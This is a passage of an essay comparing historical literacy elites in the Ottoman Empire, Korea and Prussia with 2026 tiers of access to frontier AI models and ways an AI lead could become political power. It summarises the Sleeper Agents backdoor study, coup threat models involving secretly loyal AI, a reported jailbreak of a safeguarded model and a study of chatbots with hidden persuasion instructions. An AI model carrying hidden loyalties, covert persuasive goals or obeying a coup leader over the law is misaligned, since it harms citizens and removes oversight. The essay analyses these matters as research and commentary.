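Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict of 1485 is doubtful but still think printing was severely restricted, partly because the decree for Müteferrika compares it to a bride who will be unveiled and never hidden again. But Schwartz thought Müteferrika put the decree in his first book to promote his press, so the comparison may be weak evidence of a legal restriction. Coşgel and colleagues also point out that the empire had no locally printed Muslim books before Müteferrika's. That could equally reflect a lack of customers, since by estimates they cite, only 2 or 3 percent of people could read even around 1800. Titleman,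 in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, mentions opposition from scribes and the difficulty of printing Arabic letters as other possible reasons. A press in Aleppo was also printing Christian books in Arabic letters from 1706, about twenty years before the supposed ban on printing in that script ended.

The chief jurist approved Müteferrika's press on the well-documented condition that it not print books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Qur'an or the sayings of the Prophet. These might have sold better than any others. Müteferrika and his successors published only 33 books in the eighteenth century. The government lifted the exclusion in 1802, and new presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831. But only 22 percent of those were religious, so the exclusion probably explains only part of the earlier shortage.

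Religious scholars took part in printing from the start. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) points out that the chief jurist's ruling also appointed three judges to check the printed books for mistakes. After Müteferrika died, senior judges revived the press, and in 1831 another high-ranking scholar, Mehmed Esad, became the first director of the centralised state press. Printers needed people who could compare manuscripts and correct proofs, which these men had done all their lives. According to *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025), Schwartz found something similar in Cairo, where printers took private commissions and sold their books through the existing manuscript market.

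Schwartz's case that there was no general ban on printing seems strong. The legitimacy theory may still explain why Müteferrika's press printed no religious books, and a milder version of the theory does not depend on a ban having existed. But if printing did threaten the scholars, they coped well. Their schools survived nearly two centuries of Turkish printing, until the Turkish republic closed them by law in 1924.

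### An easy alphabet in Korea

Korea's government, unlike the Ottoman one, set out to make reading easier. Educated Koreans wrote in classical Chinese, a foreign language with thousands of characters. Clerks used *idu*, a way of writing Korean with Chinese characters. According to the Korea Society, King Sejong announced a new alphabet in the winter of 1443–44 and formally proclaimed it in October 1446. Its 28 letters stood for the sounds of Korean. A scholar who helped explain it wrote that a clever man could learn it in a morning and a stupid one in ten days.

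Choe Manri, a senior scholar at the royal academy, objected to the alphabet early in 1444 on behalf of several colleagues. His petition, included in Asia for Educators' *Excerpts from the Sejong Sillok* (2022), begins by praising the alphabet as a work of divine creation. Choe then argued that Korea had always followed China's institutions and would disgrace itself if the Chinese heard about a separate script. He said that only "barbarians" such as the Mongols, the Tibetans and the Japanese had their own.

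Choe's practical objection was about careers. Clerks had to study some Chinese to use *idu*, which he thought encouraged learning. If officials could get ahead with 28 letters, he asked, why would they go through the "agony and pain" of studying Neo-Confucianism, the official philosophy? He predicted that within a few decades hardly anyone would understand Chinese characters, and that officials who had never read the sages would be unable to tell right from wrong. Choe presumably believed this, but he had also spent his life mastering the skill that the alphabet threatened.

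Sejong replied that *idu* was also meant to be useful to the people, so Choe had no reason to approve of it and reject the new alphabet. He also asked whether Choe knew anything about phonetics. Then he jailed Choe and some of the others for a night.

The king introduced his alphabet, but Choe's prediction did not come true, because the government never let officials make a career with it alone. The examinations for office stayed in classical Chinese. The Korea Times (2023) reports that aristocrats boycotted the alphabet for the rest of the dynasty and that kings learned it but kept it out of official documents. Ordinary people and many upper-class women used it for letters and stories. In 1504 King Yeonsangun banned the alphabet after finding a complaint about him written in it, though the ban did not last.

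King Gojong made the alphabet official in 1894, decreeing that laws and orders should use it as their basis, with a Chinese translation attached or the two scripts mixed. Officials did not apply the decree widely at first (Kim 2026, *Emperor Gojong Proclaims Hangeul as the National Script*). The government also abolished the old examinations that year. Japanese troops had seized the royal palace that summer, and Japan was defeating China in a war over Korea, so respect for China was no longer a good reason to keep using Chinese characters. Most Koreans still could not read. Even in 1930, official statistics put literacy at 49 percent for men and 11 percent for women (Cha 2010, *Korean education and literacy during the colonial era*).

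Korean aristocrats also owned much of the land and many slaves, so they might have kept their position even if the examinations had been in Korean. But requiring Chinese did exclude outsiders, much as the medieval church's use of Latin had. Something similar could happen with AI if courts or ministries accepted work only from approved systems, however good the free ones were.

### Schools that taught obedience

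Governments that made reading compulsory did not necessarily want their subjects to rise in society. In 1763 Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered children to attend school from about age five to thirteen. In 1779 he wrote that country children needed only a little reading and writing, because if they knew too much they would run off to the towns and want to become secretaries.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that Prussia was fairly typical. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she used new data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that, on average, democracy made little or no difference to primary enrolment. She compared changes in enrolment in countries that became democracies with changes in countries that did not, and also looked for a break in each country's own trend when it became a democracy. Her results are evidence against the idea, which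 people often assume, that voters won schooling for the poor once they had the power to demand it.

Democracy usually did not expand primary schooling, mainly because most children were already in school. On average, state-controlled primary education began almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, a majority of the population already had access to it. Democracy did expand schooling where most people had lacked it, as the usual theory predicts, but there were few such countries.

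In her next article, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan asks what undemocratic governments wanted from schools. She found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. In Chile, which she studied closely, the government put down a rebellion in several provinces in 1859 and passed a national law on primary education the next year. It then expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that the government did this to teach children there to respect authority, rather than as a concession to the provinces.

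This is better evidence of what governments hoped for than of what they achieved, because enrolment figures don't measure whether children grew up obedient. Prussia had some of the best-attended schools in Europe, but it still had a revolution in 1848. The following year, its king, Frederick William IV, told a meeting of teachers that they were to blame. His government kept the schools open, but in 1854 it cut the curriculum back towards religion and basic skills.

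Many of these countries eventually became democracies, and schooling may have helped. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *From Education to Democracy?* (2005), found that countries with more education were more democratic, but that countries where education rose faster in the late twentieth century did not democratize more than the others. Their data cover only a few decades, so education may have slower effects. A government that teaches its subjects to read can evidently stay in power for a long time, especially if it also trains the teachers and approves the textbooks.

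### Comparing the cases with Reformation Europe

Each of the other cases lacked at least one of the four conditions that had helped Luther's supporters in Germany.

| Case | Cheap copies | Competing suppliers | Language people could use | Independent institutions | Result for the elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformation Germany, 1517–1555 | Yes | Yes, in many towns | Yes, German | Princes and self-governing towns | Catholic clergy lost control in Protestant areas |
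| China, about 1550–1905 | Yes | Yes | For novels and handbooks, but not for examinations | None that could appoint officials | Kept its position until the government ended the examinations |
| Ottoman Empire, 1729 to about 1850 | Few before the 1830s | Few | Turkish, but much religious learning was in Arabic | Few for Muslims | Religious scholars adapted to printing |
| Korea, 1446–1894 | Few | Few | Yes, but not for office | None that could appoint officials | Kept its position until the government changed the rules |
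| State schooling, mainly 1800s | Yes | Often not, since the state controlled lessons | Usually the national language | Varied | Rulers often stayed in power for decades |

China had cheap books and competing printers for more than three centuries without losing its scholar-officials, so those two things are not enough to bring down an elite. Korea shows that an easy script is not enough either, and nineteenth-century schooling shows the same for mass literacy.

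It is much harder to say what would have been enough. Italy seems to have met all four conditions, with a market for books in Italian and several independent states, but its governments backed the church and it stayed Catholic. The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia had defied Rome without printing. Whether some government was willing to protect dissenters may therefore have mattered more than anything to do with books, but with so few countries to compare, one could make a similar case for several other factors.

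These cases are not a fair sample either, since China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire are in the table because their elites lasted. The elites also had different things to lose. A Chinese magistrate depended on the emperor for his post, while a Korean aristocrat could rely on his land and slaves. Studies such as Bai and Jia's avoid some of these problems by comparing districts of one country under the same laws, but nobody has done that for all four conditions.

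In China, Korea and Turkey, governments ended the old qualifications by decree or by law, after foreign armies had defeated or humiliated them. Centuries of wider reading had not ended these qualifications. Printing may still have helped to end China's examinations, since reformers had used newspapers to call for modern schools since the 1890s, but the court did not act until Japan had beaten Russia.

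## Who can use the most capable AI, and how large the gap is

The Qing government gave every prefecture a quota of examination passes, so a candidate could roughly estimate his chances. A company that wanted early use of the strongest American AI models in September 2026 had less information about its chances. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, but companies were confused about how it worked.

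Almost anyone with a phone can use some AI for free, so access to AI as a whole is far more widespread than literacy was in ancient Egypt. The 2026 restrictions applied to the newest and most capable models. How much they mattered depends on who could not use those models and how much worse the alternatives were.

### From laboratory staff to people who use no AI

Employees of the companies that build frontier models normally use them first. In the spring of 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how these companies were already using AI agents internally, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. There seems to be no public count of the employees who can use unreleased models. A few outsiders can also use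 them. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The US government also gets early access to some models. Since June it has been able to ask developers for up to 30 days' access before a release, though they can in principle refuse. It also uses some of the restricted models. The Center for AI Safety's June newsletter *AISN #75* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks. Allied governments have had less access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that in early July the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

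Organisations that a developer has approved form the next tier of access, below governments. Anthropic offers Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important computer systems. In June it announced that it would add about 150 members in more than 15 countries. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak.

In July, OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. About one user in eighteen was therefore paying. Free users usually get weaker models or tighter limits. These figures cover only one company's service, and adding up figures from every company would count many people more than once because they use several services.

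Nearly half of American adults used AI chatbots in July. Many of the others still came across AI in search summaries or customer service, sometimes without knowing it. Like the illiterate party to an Egyptian contract, they could receive text but had no say in how it was written.

Open-weight models do not fit neatly into these tiers, though a shortage of computing capacity can limit their use too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot still planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines.

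### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic began the year's restrictions in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it generally. It said the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Selected organisations could use it through a programme called Glasswing.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier AI models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, national security agencies are to run classified tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to share the early access. The developer still decides when to release the model.

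The order also moved model testing towards agencies that publish little. The Center for AI Safety notes that the order did not give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that had been evaluating AI models. Days later, officials reportedly told that body to stop making its evaluations public. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn how far ahead the restricted models were.

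On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic described its capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, so paying users had waited about two months for a model roughly as strong. But Fable had strict safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version without those strict safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations.

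Fable also had limits on helping people develop AI models. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected it of hindering competitors. Anthropic originally planned to send such requests to a weaker model without telling users, but dropped the secrecy after complaints. Secrecy would have made this access gap hard for critics to measure, because two people would have thought they were using the same model while one was getting worse answers.

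Three days after the release, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it had to suspend the model for everyone to comply. The government had reportedly acted on a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much better than any earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. If users could easily bypass the safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous.

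The suspension also covered Mythos 5. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*, reports that these were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, this small approved group could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable, the version designed for the public, remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models at the end of June.

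OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release later that month.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House would have to approve the lists of organisations in Glasswing and Daybreak, which the companies had until then drawn up themselves. One of the two said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software weaknesses, would put the White House in charge of deciding who could use new models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official answered that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation is "voluntary".

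The two accounts may be compatible. A government could leave a release to the company and still insist on seeing the list of early users. It could also call participation voluntary while everyone involved remembered what had happened to Fable. The June suspension is well documented, since Anthropic announced it and Lutnick wrote about lifting it. The claim that the White House approves individual names depends on anonymous sources and may describe an arrangement that was still being worked out.

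The order had called for a framework setting out the details within 60 days. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies on 4 August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and that outsiders could not tell whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

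People who had attended the briefings described parts of the framework to Axios' *Scoop*. It covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either. It did not cover open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

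Anthropic then tightened its own rules. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

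In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of Anthropic's next model, but CyberScoop reported it as a release delay. The difference matters because withholding a trained model creates an access gap, whereas delaying training may slow everyone down.

### What rules applied in December

In December 2026, no federal rule required an American company to get a licence before releasing a model. The June order expressly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale adds that the order includes neither compulsory safety tests nor a government veto. Amodei was still proposing laws to require testing, which suggests that it was not yet mandatory.

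But the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access under export controls. It used that power in June, and developers have to consider that it might do so again if they refuse a voluntary review. In practice the arrangement resembles licensing for some models, and Axios described it in July as an "ad-hoc licensing regime". A company that is refused approval has no published criteria to appeal to, and the licensers are harder to identify than they were in Milton and Locke's time.

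Approved organisations depend on both the developer, which must choose to offer them the restricted model, and the government, which can object or perhaps must agree first. Paying users depend mainly on the developer, which can close their accounts or refuse their requests. Developers and governments impose most of these barriers, but the price of the service and the shortage of computers also keep people out.

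The government treats open-weight models very differently. According to Axios' sources, the framework contains a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. A closed model can therefore face a month of review while a slightly older open one circulates freely. (Whether that is wise is a separate matter.)

Another American rule limits the computers that Chinese developers can use. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without having to import them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* The rule could reduce the number of good open-weight models, because Chinese companies develop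 the strongest ones, but it does not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The rule was two weeks old at the start of December, so none of the estimates of the open-weight lag can reflect much of its effect.

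### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers estimate how soon outsiders can download something as good as a restricted model by measuring the open-weight lag, which is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, 368.

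By this measure, anyone with enough computing power could download Ergo, an American model about as capable overall as the one the government had taken off the market in June. The overall score does not show whether Ergo is equally good at breaking into computers, the ability that had worried the government.

Raschka's figures also depend on when the lag is measured, since it is shorter just after an open-weight release than just before the next one. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model had come out.

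Other estimates differ more, partly because researchers test different things.

| Estimate | When | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |
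| Raschka, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |

The research group Epoch AI found that the average difference on its general index was about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch's October estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, covers only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute's lower figure for 2026 suggests that open models were catching up. Epoch's October estimate is at the top of the institute's 2026 range, but the two groups ran different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

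Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. It found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, and a model that has seen similar questions will score higher than its general ability warrants. This can inflate closed models' scores too, but the analysis suggests that it inflates open models' scores more. Three months therefore probably underestimates the lag across the whole range of work people want to do.

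Amodei has said that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large concession, and he may have had unreleased models in mind.

Even a model that is months behind the best can have serious capabilities. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A better model elsewhere may not matter much to an attacker who can do this.

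### What access costs

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's October prices as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5.

At those prices, K3.1 Pro could read a 100,000-word book and write a 1,500-word summary for about 29 cents, and Opus 5.5 could do it for about 57 cents. Hardly anyone in a rich country would go without because of either price. But an agent that works on a large program for days can process far more text. If it read 500 million tokens and wrote 20 million, the work would cost $1,200 with K3.1 Pro or $2,400 with Opus 5.5, before any discount for repeated text, and a company can justify that expense more easily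 than a student can.

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen a long way. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 and $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, which was far weaker than any of these models. The saving on a finished task is smaller than the per-token prices suggest, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text too.

Open-weight models help bring prices down. The Decoder, reporting on the AI Security Institute's tests, says that the open models were much cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access and undercut the developer, as a second printer in a German town could undercut the first. But Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cost as much as GPT-6.1 Sol at launch. Moonshot also offered a version that ran two to three times faster at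 double the price for most uses, so customers who paid more could do more work in a day with the same model.

### What a few months are worth

A three-month gap matters more when the leading companies are improving faster, and one of them seems to have sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the difference.

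METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. The estimate also concerns tasks with a clear definition of success, such as making a program pass its tests, and may not apply to tasks like drafting a treaty.

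A simple calculation shows why the pace matters. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, and a follower is always *L* months behind. The follower has today what the leader had *L* months ago, and the leader's capability has doubled *L/d* times since then. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If the pace of improvement doubles, the doubling time falls to two months and the same lag gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8. These doubling times are illustrations, not measurements. The table includes a one-month lag because a 30-day government review provides roughly that much of a head start.

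| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11.3 |

These factors apply to the length of the tasks a model can complete, which METR often uses to measure capability. Length here means how long a task would take a skilled person. If the leader's model could manage a 40-hour task, a follower three months behind could manage about 24 hours at the slower pace and 14 at the faster one. A follower seven months behind could manage about 12 hours at the slower pace and three and a half at the faster one. The same calendar lag could therefore become a much more serious access gap if progress sped up, even if open-weight models arrived as promptly as before.

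The formula holds only if followers speed up when the leader does, so that the lag stays the same. Otherwise, the gap would keep growing. If the leader's capability doubled every two months and a follower's doubled every four, the leader's would double six times in a year and the follower's three times. That would multiply the initial gap by eight.

So far the public record does not look like that. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, was 71 days behind. Followers may be keeping up because they use AI in their own research or learn from models that the leaders have published. But the leaders may have pulled ahead with models that nobody outside can test.

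### What the lag leaves out

The calculation compares one copy of a model with another, but people also differ greatly in how much use they can afford. At $10 per million tokens written, a person with $20 can buy 2 million tokens and a company with $20 million can buy 2 trillion. The company can run thousands of agents at once and have others check the results, which is more like employing an office of scribes than being able to read. Running many copies would help enormously with searching millions of files for a weakness, but not much with a task that no copy could do.

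People also differ in how skillfully they use AI. Axios reports that Americans mostly use chatbots to look up information, while experienced users have spent hundreds of hours learning to run long coding and research jobs. Giving everyone the newest model might do little to narrow this skill gap. AI skills are probably easier to learn than hieroglyphic writing was, though the tools change every few weeks.

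Two people may also use the same underlying model with different permissions. An approved organisation can ask Mythos 5 to find and exploit weaknesses, but Fable 5 should refuse the same request from a paying user. The two models could still score equally on a general test. For cybersecurity, the public's wait is longer than the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable, because Anthropic intended Fable's safeguards to withhold some of the relevant abilities altogether.

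Unreleased models are the hardest to account for. Raschka compares only publicly sold models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model three months behind the public version would be five months behind the one available to the company's staff. With capability doubling every two months, the extra two months would widen the gap from a factor of 2.8 to 5.7.

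A pause on releases makes this more likely. While Anthropic holds back new frontier models, open-weight developers can catch up with Fable 5.2, and the gap that outsiders can see may shrink unless rivals release something better. Anthropic has also restricted its own staff, so they may not get very far ahead. But outsiders cannot check how far ahead they are without evaluators inside the company, and in November even METR could publish only part of what it had learned there.

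## How a lead in AI could become political power

A lead in AI becomes political power only if it helps someone prevail over a court, a legislature or a rival official. AI can now do some of the work that gave literate elites their authority, such as running a ruler's administration, producing proof in disputes and telling people what to believe. Its owner can also use it to make discoveries and keep them secret, which was never a large part of a scribe's job.

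### Officials who might refuse

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor of Germany. Most senior officials in the ministries refused to work for him. The central bank withheld the money he needed for his soldiers because nobody authorized to sign for it had done so. A general strike cut off the city's trains, electricity and water, and Kapp gave up after four days. The officials' refusal contradicts Weber's view that trained officials would work for anyone who gained control of them.

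Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems took over enough of these jobs and followed only the leader's instructions, the leader could act without persuading anyone.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design. A head of state might order the ministries and the armed forces to install AI systems that follow his commands even when they break the law. The leaders of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, sell it to the army and wait for a chance to use it. Or a few people in a company or a government might keep the strongest models to themselves and use many copies for this work until they could take over.

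History supports the argument's premise that coups often fail because subordinates do not cooperate. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit did not carry out its orders to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

The forecast is less certain. An AI system could have drafted Kapp's decrees and perhaps moved his money, but it could not have run Berlin's waterworks unless somebody had already automated them. A ruler who wants to govern without human cooperation has to replace many people first. Those people, or a court or legislature, may notice while they can still stop him.

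A model secretly trained to be loyal to someone would be harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a loyalty that had to guide a model through a coup would be far more complicated than a switch triggered by a date, so auditors might find it more easily.

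In the United States, a small group has already used AI to get around the usual officials. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pushed out thousands of federal employees. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used an AI model to pick out contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

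The engineer had used a cheap model that was already out of date, and current models would make far fewer mistakes of this kind. It matters more for political power that one engineer did the first review, which would normally have occupied many contract officers, some of whom might have objected. Anyone could have used the same model, but he could do the review only because the president had given DOGE authority over the department.

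The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), attributes part of what DOGE did to exaggerated ideas about AI. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not guarantee a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They expect the combination of imperfect AI and complicated human institutions to produce a mess. That forecast seems reasonable for a whole government, but it is less reassuring about a coup, which might need only a few offices to work for a few days.

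### Disputes in court and outside it

Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, argues that unequal access to AI will soon give people with money an even greater advantage in court. Unlike landlords, tenants usually don't hire lawyers, though a figure he cites suggests that having one lowers a tenant's chance of eviction by 35 percentage points. Big law firms are now building their own AI models, while people who represent themselves are unsure whether they may use AI.

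Frazier's article is an opinion piece, and the 35-point difference is between having a lawyer and having none, so it does not show what happens when both sides have AI and one side's is better. Another figure he cites suggests that AI could help tenants more than landlords. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, found that when law professors compared answers to complex legal questions, they preferred AI's answers to other professors' 75 percent of the time. A tenant who could get such answers on her phone would gain a great deal, while her landlord already has a lawyer. Frazier recognizes this but doubts that people like her will get enough access. His example is a restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas, whose free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges.

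Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how people who are often in court can gain something closer to political power than a win in a single case. A company with hundreds of similar cases can settle the ones that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones that might set a useful one. Over time it influences the law that applies to everyone else. With AI agents reading every file, it could choose its cases much more carefully than a firm of lawyers could. But judges would still decide them, and a legislature could still change the law.

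People settle many disputes without a judge, and they may soon leave some of the bargaining to AI agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents of unequal ability negotiate, the side with the weaker agent predictably loses. The paper leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequality, in which rich people already hire better negotiators.

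Agents could also flood a government consultation with fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used simple software and invented names to submit 7.7 million of them, all in favour of keeping the rules. The commission repealed the rules anyway, as its majority had intended from the start. AI would make fake comments much harder to spot because each one could be different, but officials who have already made up their minds could ignore them just as easily.

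### Persuasion

A parish priest in the Middle Ages could address most of his village every week. A company with a popular chatbot reaches far more people, and the chatbot talks to each of them separately. In May 2025, users quickly noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had begun raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

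*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler chatbot would do better. The researchers built one with web search and most other features of a commercial product, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when participants had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

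For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those other groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about universal basic income.

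Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, since its confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

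Basic income rarely came up, so the chatbot could seldom argue about it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home screen, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study.

Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. If the hidden instructions made no difference to the 40 percent who never saw the subject mentioned, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

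*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom that measured what people do as well as what they think. AI models urged participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked to an AI model about something neutral. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

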